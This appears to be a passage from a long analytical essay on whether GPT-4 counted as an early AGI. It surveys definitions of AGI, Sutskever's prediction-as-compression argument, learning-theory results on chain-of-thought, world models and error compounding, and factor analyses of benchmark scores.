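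*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) traces the term "AGI" to a 1997 article by Mark Gubrud on military technology. Gubrud used it for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. From 2001, Legg and Ben Goertzel popularised the term for a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do. GPT-4 falls short of Gubrud's definition, but the later one doesn't specify which tasks or which people, so Chen and colleagues can fairly claim to be using a version of it.

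Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that similar behaviour can have different causes. They cite pigeons that learned to pick out photographs containing people and could then do the same with new photographs, though nobody concludes from this that the pigeons reason flexibly. They also cite a study in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the models tended to give a firm answer.

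That is a real weakness in the models, but the researchers found it by looking at behaviour. They needed a better test that included uncertain cases, as Agüera y Arcas and Norvig recommend. The argument about processes therefore adds little to the stronger argument about novelty. If a model does well on familiar questions by using a shortcut, slightly different questions should expose it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues mention medical models that stayed accurate with key information missing but became unstable after small changes. The defenders' comparison with human error does not answer this, because a person who knows medicine would not usually fail in that way. However, the critics don't say how much robustness would be enough, and people can also struggle with unfamiliar questions.

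They also say that language models struggle with long reasoning and depend on people to set up and correct their work. The Riemann proof, which came later, is strong evidence against the first claim in mathematics, but it fits the second fairly well because Alpöge chose the direction.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a more basic objection at Daily Nous. A look-up table with a stored reply for every possible input could handle any conversation without being intelligent. Nobody could build such a table, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens. Maudlin knows this; his point is that intelligent behaviour does not logically guarantee intelligence. He is right, but the Comment's argument requires only the weaker claim that behaviour is good evidence of intelligence. Maudlin adds that we should also use everything else we know about a system as evidence,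 including how its makers built it. That is reasonable, though what we know does not necessarily count against language models, which can't be look-up tables of this kind.

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues that we have no need to attribute intelligence to language models, because statistical prediction of tokens is a sufficient explanation of what they do, whereas we lack a full explanation of human thought. By his standard, establishing AGI would require behaviour that the known mechanism can't fully explain. No computer could meet this standard, because a program's mechanism always accounts for its output. The same standard would count against people if neuroscientists completely explained the brain. Knowing the task a network was trained on also doesn't tell us how it produces a particular answer. Bergen, who co-wrote the Comment, says that we still lack a detailed account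 of how the models' abilities emerged.

Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, considers the argument circular. Developers build language models to produce the outward signs of thought, so those signs can't also serve as the test for it. This is a good objection to the Turing test, which a model passes by sounding human. It is much weaker for tasks where sounding right is not enough, such as writing a proof that has to compile in Lean. Salvaggio himself accepts that code either runs or doesn't.

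A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) argues that a fairer comparison would account for resources, since a person with a model's memory and computing power might do at least as well. The commenter adds that firing a projectile from a huge cannon does not achieve flight as a bird does. But this argument is about efficiency, and Legg and Hutter observed in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call it more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller.

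*Turing cycles*, a blog post about the Comment, describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so language models have it in one sense but not in another. Exact definitions make it possible to specify those senses.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite Legg and Hutter in support of the original meaning of AGI. Legg and Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn this into a formula:

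Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

The agent π is a rule for choosing the next action based on everything that has happened so far. An environment μ is anything, such as a game, that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the complexity of μ, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

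The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit needed to describe it. If one game needs 10 bits and another needs 20, their weights are about one thousandth and one millionth. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. A sensible person asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

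Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A crude program that records which action has led to reward after each observation scores higher, since it can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment. GPT-4 would surely outscore Deep Blue too. If a user described a simple game in the prompt and reported the reward after each move, GPT-4 would often find the pattern through in-context learning.

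We can't use the formula to decide whether that makes GPT-4 an AGI. Υ has no threshold above which a system counts as general, and Legg and Hutter did not know how high a person would score. No program can compute K exactly, and Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes it difficult to build a practical test. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure length, and choosing a different language can change how agents rank.

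The weighting suits GPT-4 poorly because very simple abstract games dominate the sum. The human world that GPT-4's training text describes would take a very long program to specify, so it counts for almost nothing. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the emphasis on many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

The definition also supports the critics less than they suggest. Legg and Hutter write that they do "not care whether an agent looks intelligent on the inside". Their agent gets its goal from outside, through the reward, so it need not set its own goals. On both points, Legg and Hutter are closer to Chen and colleagues than to the critics.

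### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues, who include Legg, do provide thresholds. Their grid has one column for narrow systems and one for general systems, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The rows are levels of performance. "Emerging" systems perform at the level of an unskilled person, and "Competent" systems reach at least the median for adults who have the relevant skill. "Expert" and "Exceptional" systems reach the 90th and 99th percentiles, and "Superhuman" systems outperform everyone. To earn a level in the general column, a system has to reach it on most tasks.

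In September 2023 Morris and colleagues rated the leading chatbots "Competent" at short essays and simple programming but only "Emerging" at most other tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy, which made them "Emerging AGI" overall. Morris and colleagues agree with Agüera y Arcas and Norvig that generality is crucial, but they also require performance. In their view, a model that can write code, but not reliably correct code, is not yet general enough.

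A proponent can therefore cite this grid to argue that GPT-4 is a kind of AGI, and an opponent can reply that the name is generous. Morris and colleagues think that "Competent AGI" best matches most earlier ideas of AGI, and no public system had reached that level when they wrote. They place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition at "Emerging". They place OpenAI's definition, which requires systems to outperform people at most economically valuable work, three levels higher, at "Exceptional".

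It is uncertain whether GPT-4 reaches even the lowest level. The grid doesn't list the tasks a system must be tested on or say what share it must pass. The general column also explicitly requires the ability to learn new skills, which GPT-4 meets if learning within one prompt is enough, but not if it has to keep the skill afterward.

### A score out of 100

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take their ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of human test results. Each ability is worth up to 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI. Marcus is one of the paper's many authors.

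| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

By this definition, GPT-4 was far from AGI. It did best in general knowledge, which a model can learn from text, and scored zero on reasoning about new problems. The reasoning tasks include planning a trip under several constraints and working out whether a shopper knows that the crisps in a closed can are mouldy.

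The exact total is less reliable than the profile of individual scores. The zero for vision must refer to a text-only version, since OpenAI had shown GPT-4 explaining a funny photograph. Graders assess many of the tasks by hand, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect different people to reach different totals. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the weights, the treatment of vision and memory, and the way of combining the scores could all be chosen differently. If vision and hearing were left out, GPT-4 would score 27 out of 80, or 34%, and GPT-5 would score 59%.

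Adding up the points also lets strengths hide a missing ability. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a different way to combine the ten scores. Simply multiplying them would give both models zero, because neither can store new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system with 90 points but no long-term storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile of scores. The LessWrong post *a bad definition of agi* argues that even the profile may miss whatever makes GPT-5 seem shallow next to a twelve-year-old.

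The zero for memory storage matters for agents too. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for workarounds such as giving a model an enormous prompt to make up for its lack of long-term memory, which they consider a brittle substitute. A supporter of the agent claim could answer that a harness that stores and retrieves information well is a legitimate part of the agent, just as a person may keep a diary. The two sides would then give the same agent different scores.

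Hendrycks and colleagues have published no later official score. Their website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still uses the 2025 table for its frontier model. The 57-point score is therefore a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

### What "early version" has to mean

A score above zero can't be enough to make something an early AGI, because a pocket calculator should earn the single point that Hendrycks and colleagues give for quick sums. A wide range of uses isn't enough either, because Legg and Hutter's crude record-keeping program works almost anywhere, but badly. If "early AGI" means only "forerunner of AGI", it also covers Shannon's method of copying words out of books.

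To exclude these, the phrase needs a minimum level, set before anyone tests the system. "Emerging AGI" is a reasonable candidate if the tasks include some that the developers did not train for individually. GPT-4 plausibly meets it if learning within a prompt counts.

ENIAC was an early general-purpose computer because its successors needed more speed, memory and reliability, but not a different principle. The Differential Analyzer lacked something essential to general-purpose computing. This comparison suggests that, to count as an early AGI, GPT-4 must also have had every ability essential to general intelligence, at least in weak form.

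The rise in the reasoning score from 0 for GPT-4 to 7 for GPT-5 supports the proponents, since both are language models, though developers added much more reinforcement learning in between. The score for long-term memory stayed at zero. If notes kept by a harness turn out to be enough memory for AGI, GPT-4 will look like ENIAC, an early general-purpose computer. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a real solution might instead be a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it gains experience. If AGI needs something like that, GPT-4 will look more like the Differential Analyzer, a machine built to solve differential equations.

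## Theory: why predicting data about the world might produce general ability

People who agree on a definition of AGI could still disagree about whether more varied data can supply what GPT-4 lacked. The best-known theoretical argument that it can comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist when it released GPT-4. He explained it to Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA, the day after the release. *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023) gives a transcript of their conversation.

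### From predicting text to modelling the world

Sutskever starts with how people produce text. They notice some of what happens in the world, form beliefs and intentions, and write. Patterns in the text therefore depend on the world and on the writers' minds, and in this sense text is "a projection of the world". A network learning to predict text can begin with shallow patterns, such as which words often occur together. Once it has learned those, it can improve further only by learning facts about whatever produced the text. Sutskever concludes that a network that predicts text very accurately has learned a compressed, usable representation of that process, and that better prediction makes the representation more detailed.

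His example is a detective novel. On the last page, the detective gathers the suspects and says, "The murderer's name is …" Grammar narrows the next word to a name, and word counts may favour the characters who appear most often. But a reader has to follow the clues to give the right name a high probability.

An experiment at OpenAI encouraged him. Before the first GPT model, researchers there trained a small network to predict the next character in unlabelled Amazon reviews, and found one neuron that tracked whether a review was positive or negative. The network presumably learned the distinction because it helps predict the words that follow.

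Sutskever also thinks that text can make up for missing senses, given enough of it. A network that has never processed an image can still learn that red is closer to orange than to blue, because information about colours gradually finds its way into text. He estimates that people hear about a billion words in a lifetime, so they rely heavily on sight, whereas a network can train on trillions. He therefore describes the relation between text and vision as an "exchange rate" rather than a limit on what text can teach.

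Bill Benzon, who writes the blog New Savanna, objects that text reflects what people think about the world, not the world itself, so a text predictor could at best approximate people's mental models. This objection fits an essay about Paris by someone who has never been there. It is less convincing for tide tables, instrument logs and records of chess games, which depend on the Moon, the equipment and the rules of chess regardless of what anyone believes. Sutskever can also accept part of the objection, since he counts people's thoughts and feelings among the things a predictor has to model. Xi and colleagues report a similar proposal, that language models can sometimes infer a writer's beliefs and intentions, roughly and partially, from the text so far.

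Still, a model that learns to predict people also learns to predict their mistakes. In another interview from 2023, Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, the interviewer asks how such a model could ever do better than people. Sutskever answers that one could ask it what a person with far greater insight would do, and that a good enough model could extrapolate from ordinary people. He gives no reason to expect the extrapolation to be accurate. Always picking the model's most likely answer is a simpler method that works in some cases. Suppose that 60% of the texts that answer a question get it right and the others make various mistakes. A perfect predictor gives the right answer a probability of 0.6, so this method picks it every time. But if 60% of the texts make the same mistake, the method picks that mistake every time.

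Sutskever told Patel that the prediction approach would go very far but was probably not quite the form AGI would take. He told Huang that pretraining does not specify how the model should behave, and that post-training does this without teaching new knowledge. That account is out of date, because developers now use reinforcement learning to improve models' abilities in mathematics and programming as well as their behaviour. His argument therefore explains only part of what made recent models capable.

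### The cost of a prediction in bits

The mathematics of prediction shows which parts of this argument are theorems. If a model gives an outcome probability q and that outcome occurs, the model's loss is −log₂ q bits, which is the training loss from before in a different unit. The loss is 1 bit if the model gave the outcome a probability of 0.5, about 0.15 bits if it gave 0.9, and about 6.6 bits if it gave 0.01.

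Now take a fair coin. A model that gives heads a probability of 0.5 pays 1 bit per toss. A model that gives heads 0.9 pays 0.15 bits for each head but 3.32 for each tail, or 1.74 on average. The extra 0.74 bits are the price of being wrong about the coin. In general, if p is the true distribution and q is the model's, the average cost, called the cross-entropy, splits into two parts:

H(p, q) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

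where

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / q(x)].

The entropy of the data, H(p), is the randomness that no model can remove. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(p‖q), is the extra loss that comes from the difference between the model's distribution q and the true distribution p. It is never negative, and it is zero only if q equals p. Since training cannot change H(p), it can lower the loss only by reducing the divergence.

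This part of Sutskever's argument is solid. A model with a divergence of exactly zero would predict every text as well as anyone could from the preceding words, including the last pages of detective novels. Real models have a small divergence, and a model with a small average divergence can still fail badly on particular words. Suppose a novel has five suspects. A model that ignores the clues and gives each suspect a probability of 0.2 has a loss of 2.32 bits on the murderer's name, while a model that follows the clues and gives the murderer 0.9 has a loss of 0.15 bits. The difference of 2.17 bits is large for one word, but averaged over a novel of 100,000 tokens it is only about 0.00002 bits per token. Training therefore rewards following the clues only very slightly, and a network may improve its grammar and knowledge of facts for a long time before it learns to follow them.

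The formula also covers only the texts that p produces. If a kind of problem never occurs in the data, two models can both have zero divergence and still give completely different answers to it. Low loss alone therefore does not guarantee that a model will generalise out of distribution.

### Prediction as compression

Sutskever prefers to talk about compression, for which there is also an exact result. A method called arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a program that shrinks files without losing anything. The method divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the part that belongs to the actual token, divides that part among the possible second tokens, and so on. If "Neil" had a probability of 0.9 and "Armstrong" then had 0.99, the remaining interval is 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891 wide. The final width equals the probability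 the model gave to the whole text, and a binary number of about −log₂(width) bits is enough to identify the interval. A recipient with the same model can repeat the divisions and recover the text.

The length of the compressed file is therefore almost exactly the sum of the prediction losses. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that how well this method compresses depends almost entirely on how good the predictions are. A compressor can also be used as a predictor, because storing a continuation in fewer bits implicitly assigns it a higher probability.

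Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues tested this in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), using a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, small greyscale pieces of photographs, and recorded speech. They compared ordinary compression programs with Chinchilla 70B, a 70-billion-weight language model trained on text, and with small networks they trained only on Wikipedia. The table gives each compressed file's size as a percentage of the original.

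| Compressor | Wikipedia | Photographs | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip (general-purpose) | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| PNG (made for images) | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC (made for audio) | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| Small network, Wikipedia only | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |

The photographs and speech are a better test than Wikipedia, which was in Chinchilla's training data. Chinchilla was trained on text, yet it compressed them better than programs designed for them. Delétang and colleagues attribute this to in-context learning, in which the model picks up the patterns in each sample as it processes it. The small network more than doubled the size of the same files. This fits the idea that broad data produce broad ability, but Chinchilla was also more than 20,000 times bigger than the small network, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the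 data.

The percentages leave out the size of the model. Chinchilla's weights take up 140 gigabytes, so the model and the compressed file together would be about 140 times bigger than the original gigabyte. This matters for Sutskever's argument because a network is forced to find patterns that cover many cases only when it lacks the room to store its training text word for word. Delétang and colleagues estimate that, once its own size is counted, a model of this kind saves space only on terabytes of data or more.

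Compressing data well does not prove that a system understands it. Gzip shrinks Wikipedia to a third of its size largely by finding repeated strings of characters. To infer that a language model has a model of the world because it compresses text well, we must also assume that its loss keeps falling after it has learned the shallow patterns.

Hector Zenil, a researcher at King's College London, also thinks compression is central to intelligence. In *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (Nautilus, 2026), he describes the history of science as a history of compression, in which a few laws replaced long lists of planetary positions. His team asked language models to find and continue the rules behind sequences. The models did badly as the sequences became more complex, and some newer versions did worse than older ones. Zenil concludes that the models only recombine what they have seen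 and can do nothing new beyond that. Such a general conclusion is hard to reconcile with the disproof of the unit distance conjecture a month before his interview appeared. Still, his results show that a model can compress ordinary text very well and fail to find simple rules that rarely appear in it.

### Why variety matters, and where it stops helping

Suppose a point in space has the coordinates x = 3, y = 5 and z = 2, and a learner sees only its projections. The projection (x, y) = (3, 5) contains no information about z. Adding the projection (x, z) = (3, 2) gives the learner z, but a thousand more copies of (x, y) would not. If each copy contained a random measurement error, averaging a thousand of them would only make the estimates of x and y about 32 times more precise, since the error shrinks with the square root of the number of copies.

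Variety also stops helping once the learner has all three coordinates, because the projection (y, z) then serves only as a check. If the point also has a temperature that no projection records, more projections won't reveal it.

Sutskever proposed a way to measure the structure two datasets share in an August 2023 talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, which the LessWrong post *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"* transcribes. If a good compressor needs fewer bits for the datasets joined together than for the two compressed separately, the saving measures their shared structure. For example, suppose the data are two projections, (x, y) and (x, z), and each coordinate takes 10 bits. Stored separately, the projections take 40 bits. Stored together, they take 30, because x needs to appear only once. The shared 10 bits show that the projections belong to the same point,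 and z adds 10 new bits.

An exact copy of (x, y) shares all 20 of its bits and adds no new ones. A projection of some unrelated point adds 20 new bits but shares none, so it does not help locate the first point. The most useful new data overlap with the old data enough to connect with them and also contain information the old data lack. "Large and diverse" is therefore a poor description of the data proponents need, since it also fits a huge collection of unrelated random files.

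The structure that two datasets share can show how they correspond, even without paired examples. Sutskever mentions simple ciphers that replace each letter with another. Someone with plenty of coded and ordinary English, but no sentence in both forms, can usually recover the key, because only one substitution gives the coded text the statistics of English. He suggests that unpaired English and French texts constrain translation in the same way.

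Sutskever then describes an ideal compressor, which finds the shortest program that outputs the data. The length of that program is the measure of complexity that Legg and Hutter used to weight environments. The ideal compressor is never worse than another compressor by more than the length of the other's code, because it could always include a copy of that code. It would therefore use everything in one dataset that helps compress another. But no computer can run it in general. Sutskever connects it to real models by arguing that a neural network is a kind of circuit, so adjusting its weights resembles searching through small programs. He presents this as an analogy and offers no proof that training finds anything close to the shortest program.

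Even the ideal compressor is guaranteed only to make the most of the extra data, which Sutskever says may hold the whole answer or be totally useless. His theory gives a reason to expect that training extracts much of what varied data contain, but it doesn't support the claim that the data contain everything general intelligence needs. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Intelligence as Compression*, Sutskever said in 2025 that the central unsolved problem was that models generalise dramatically worse than people.

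### Learning from worked steps

*Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) proves a theorem that appears to support the data claim much more strongly. For any function that a computer can calculate efficiently, there is a dataset from which even a very simple next-token predictor will learn to approximate it. Malach concludes that if some computer program could realise AGI, then in theory a next-token predictor could learn it from the right data.

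The theorem works because the training data show every intermediate step. Take the function XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of two bits a and b is 1. A linear predictor, which only adds up weighted inputs and checks whether the total passes a threshold, cannot compute XOR in one go. But it can do so if it first writes down an extra token c:

c = 1 if a + b ≥ 2, otherwise 0

answer = 1 if a + b − 2c ≥ 1, otherwise 0.

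If both bits are 1, then c is 1 and the second total is 2 − 2 = 0, so the answer is 0. If only one bit is 1, c is 0 and the answer is 1. Longer calculations break into many such steps, with one token for each. These intermediate tokens also make learning far easier. For example, a model might have to learn whether a hidden selection of n bits has an odd sum. If it sees only inputs and answers, standard training methods need a number of training steps that grows like 2ⁿ. The task becomes manageable if each example includes a number of intermediate tokens that grows only with log n.

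Malach also trained a fairly simple network, which lacked the attention mechanism modern LLMs rely on, to multiply pairs of four-digit numbers. Its training examples included the whole calculation. On pairs it had not seen, it got the exact answer 96.9% of the time, compared with 5.3% for GPT-4. It could not do anything else, so the experiment shows how much good data can improve one skill but gives little evidence about general ability.

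The theorem requires "the right data", meaning a complete record of the program's internal steps. To produce that record for an AGI program, somebody would already need the program. Human text leaves out most of the steps in people's thinking. The guarantee also applies only to new inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training examples. Malach's proof rebuts the claim that a next-token predictor could never reason, since it shows that the method itself does not limit what a system can learn to compute, but it leaves open whether the internet or any other existing dataset is enough.

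*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) brings the theory somewhat closer to real models. Malach's general result allows a different predictor at each step, and requires more examples as the chain of steps gets longer. Joshi and colleagues use the same predictor at every step, as an LLM does, and show that the number of examples then need not depend on the length of the chain. They also analyse the case where the learner sees only questions and final answers and has to work out the steps in between, which is closer to most human text.

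### A proof that learning human-like thought is infeasible

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, reach the opposite conclusion. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many perfect examples as she likes of situations and of how people behave in them. She may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find a program of limited size that picks a human-like behaviour noticeably more often than chance would. They argue that this is intractable: the time it takes grows so fast with the complexity of the situations that no realistic computer could manage it. Since real engineers have worse data, they conclude that any system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind.

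The proof uses a problem that another researcher had already shown to be hard. Given strings of bits, each labeled 0 or 1, the task is to decide whether a short program predicts every label or no short program does appreciably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. If Dr. Ingenia had a learning method that always worked, one could run it on the strings and test the resulting program on new ones. A score clearly above 50% would mean that a short program predicts every label. Her method would thus solve the hard problem quickly, so no such method can exist unless computer scientists are badly wrong about which problems are hard.

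*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies the gap in this argument. The proof requires a method that works on any data, including bit strings constructed to be difficult, but Dr. Ingenia needs only a method that works on human behaviour, which is highly structured. Human chess moves, for example, obey the rules of chess. A method could succeed on human behaviour but fail on the constructed strings, in which case the proof fails. If the method must succeed on all possible data, the theorem is correct but shows only that some functions are unlearnable, which computer scientists have known since 1984.

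Guerzhoy adds that one could replace "human-like intelligence" with "recognising the images in ImageNet", a standard collection of labelled photographs, without changing the mathematics. The proof would then show that image recognition is infeasible, although neural networks have done it for years. This refutes the proof as published. One could try to repair it by showing that some part of human behaviour is as hard to learn as the constructed strings, perhaps because people can carry out almost any algorithm. Guerzhoy answers that people usually need pen and paper to do this, and that including the written steps in the data may make the learning problem easier, a claim that Malach's theorem supports.

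As Guerzhoy says, the failure of the proof does not show that learning human-like thought is feasible. Still, no method learns well from every kind of data. Success always depends on a good match between the data and the learner's inductive biases, its built-in preferences for some patterns over others. The data claim is incomplete because it requires only enough varied data, and the same data could be enough for one kind of network and not for another.

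### Whether a general agent needs a world model

Opponents of the 2023 argument said that AGI needs a world model, and Sutskever said that prediction produces one, but they may not have meant the same thing. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use "world model" for anything from video generators to learned simulators. A representation of whatever produced a text is useful for predicting more text, but an agent choosing actions needs to predict the results of its possible actions.

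Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, use the term in this second sense. Their world model is an estimate of the probability P that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. They consider an agent that can pursue any goal made up of at most n subgoals, and whose chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. They prove that one can then work out the environment's probabilities from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

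√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

The proof relies on giving the agent a series of either-or goals. In a simplified example, a lever opens a door with some unknown probability. The agent can aim for the door to open at most 50 times in 100 pulls or more than 50 times, and its first action shows which goal it chose. The threshold then rises to 51, 52 and so on. If a competent agent switches goals when the threshold is around 70, we can infer from its choices alone that the lever works about 70% of the time.

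For a probability of 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the maximum error is about 0.075 when the agent can handle goals with 101 subgoals, and 0.0075 with 10,001. A fairly capable agent may still have learned nothing about rare events. If the true probability is 0.001, the maximum error with 101 subgoals is almost 0.005, nearly five times the probability. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate results needs no world model.

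The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent sees the current state completely, that the rules never change and that every state can be reached from every other. These conditions fit a board game better than office work. Richens and colleagues' experiment was small, with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but they could still recover an accurate model of the environment as long as the agent did well on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to partly visible environments and less general agents.

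If the result carries over to realistic settings, it undermines the contrast between language models and systems with world models. An agent that reliably achieved long and varied goals would have a world model even if nobody had built one in. But the result does not show whether GPT-4 had one, because GPT-4 did not reliably achieve long goals. The theorem also infers a world model from general ability, whereas Sutskever's argument needs to show that learning from data produces a world model and that this leads to general ability. Richens and colleagues also stress that they have not shown that an agent uses its world model to plan. Studies that look for world models inside networks address that question more directly.

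The proof does not require the agent to succeed at every possible goal, because a set of n simple goals is enough to determine the probabilities. In principle, then, an agent that has learned a modest but well-chosen variety of tasks has the information it needs for any other task in the same environment. This is probably the closest that theory comes to showing that varied training produces general agents.

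Richens and colleagues show that an agent needs strictly more knowledge to adapt to new environments than to pursue new goals in an old one. In a familiar place, for example, an agent can achieve all its goals if it knows that air pressure and the needle of a barometer move together. If somebody jams the needle, the agent also needs to know which one causes the other to move. The researchers conclude that training a general agent for the real world is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of that world, and that some learning on the job will be unavoidable. GPT-4 could learn on the job only within a single prompt.

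### Do errors compound?

LeCun has a separate argument against building on next-token prediction, which concerns long outputs. Suppose each token has a probability e of being a mistake that takes the answer off course. If mistakes are independent and the model never recovers from one, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ.

If a model has a 1% chance of error on each token, errors are independent, and any error makes the answer wrong, the probability that a 1,000-token answer is correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004.

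The arithmetic is right, and the underlying effect is real. When Delétang and colleagues had Chinchilla complete the missing halves of photographs one pixel at a time, the results got worse as the errors accumulated. But the conclusion is very sensitive to the assumption that the model never recovers. If it notices and repairs a share r of its mistakes, the effective error rate falls to e(1 − r). For 1,000 tokens and an initial error rate of 1%, that gives:

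| Share of errors corrected | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00004 |
| 50% | 0.007 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 99% | 0.90 |
| 99.9% | 0.99 |

The formula also doesn't account for harmless errors in language. Most sentences have many acceptable continuations, and an odd choice of word rarely ruins a proof. Dangerous mistakes, such as a wrong sign or a false assumption, are a minority of tokens.

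Better training can lower the error rate. To get a whole chain of T steps right with probability 1 − ε, Malach's analysis requires an error rate of ε/T at each step. For 1,000 steps and a 90% chance of success, that is 0.01%, the same rate that results from correcting 99% of the errors in the table. The compounding argument therefore shows how reliable next-token predictors have to be at long tasks, not that they must fail at them. This fits Sutskever's remark in 2023 that unreliability was the biggest obstacle to making the models useful.

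If the error rate stays fixed, correcting errors only delays failure. With 99% of errors corrected, the chance of success falls from 0.90 at 1,000 tokens to 0.37 at 10,000 and practically zero at a million. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge and Claude found could not have reached 17 million lines of valid Lean if Claude's mistakes had accumulated. Lean rejects an invalid step whenever it occurs, so a mistake delays the proof but does not spoil the rest of it.

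An agent planning a marketing campaign has no such check. Its mistakes are also unlikely to be independent, because a false assumption in the first paragraph stays in the prompt and affects everything that follows. The misunderstanding that caused an error can also stop the model from noticing it, so asking it to review its own work may help much less than the table suggests.

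## Benchmark scores across many tasks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and developers publish scores on dozens of them with each new model. GPT-4 did well in many subjects at once, which was a large part of the case for calling it an early AGI. But high scores across many subjects could come from one general ability, from many separate abilities, or from test questions appearing in the training data. Psychologists have tried to distinguish the first two explanations in people for more than a century, and some researchers now apply their methods to language models.

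### One factor behind many tests

Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. When every pair of tests in a set correlates positively, psychologists call the pattern a positive manifold. A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means they have no such relation. For people, the average correlation between mental tests is about 0.45 to 0.50.

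Principal component analysis shows how well a single number could stand in for all of a subject's scores. The analyst first rescales every test so that its scores have an average of 0 and a variance, or spread, of 1. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the tests that varies most from subject to subject. If K tests all have the same positive correlation r with one another, this component explains the following share of the total variance:

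share = [1 + (K − 1)r] / K.

If four tests are uncorrelated, the best single summary score captures 25% of the variation among subjects, the lowest possible share. If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.9, it captures 92.5%, which is nearly all of the variation.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, treats models as test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. He collected published scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, though more than half of the model-benchmark pairs had no score. Nineteen models had complete scores on five benchmarks, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, contest mathematics, programming and PhD-level science. A single component explained 90% of the variance in these scores, compared with 40–60% in typical studies of people. On a scale where the weakest of the nineteen models scores 0 and the strongest 100, GPT-3.5 scored 14 and GPT-4 scored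 58.

A much larger study, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024), supports the same conclusion. It started with 3,862 models from a public website, removed near-copies, and analysed the remaining 591 on 12 tests. All correlations between tests were positive, averaging 0.73, and a general factor explained about 66% of the variance. This is not directly comparable with Krakauer's 90%, because the study used a different method that also allows for narrower factors. The 66% figure may also be somewhat high, because the tests covered only language, knowledge and mathematics, not vision, memory span or speed.

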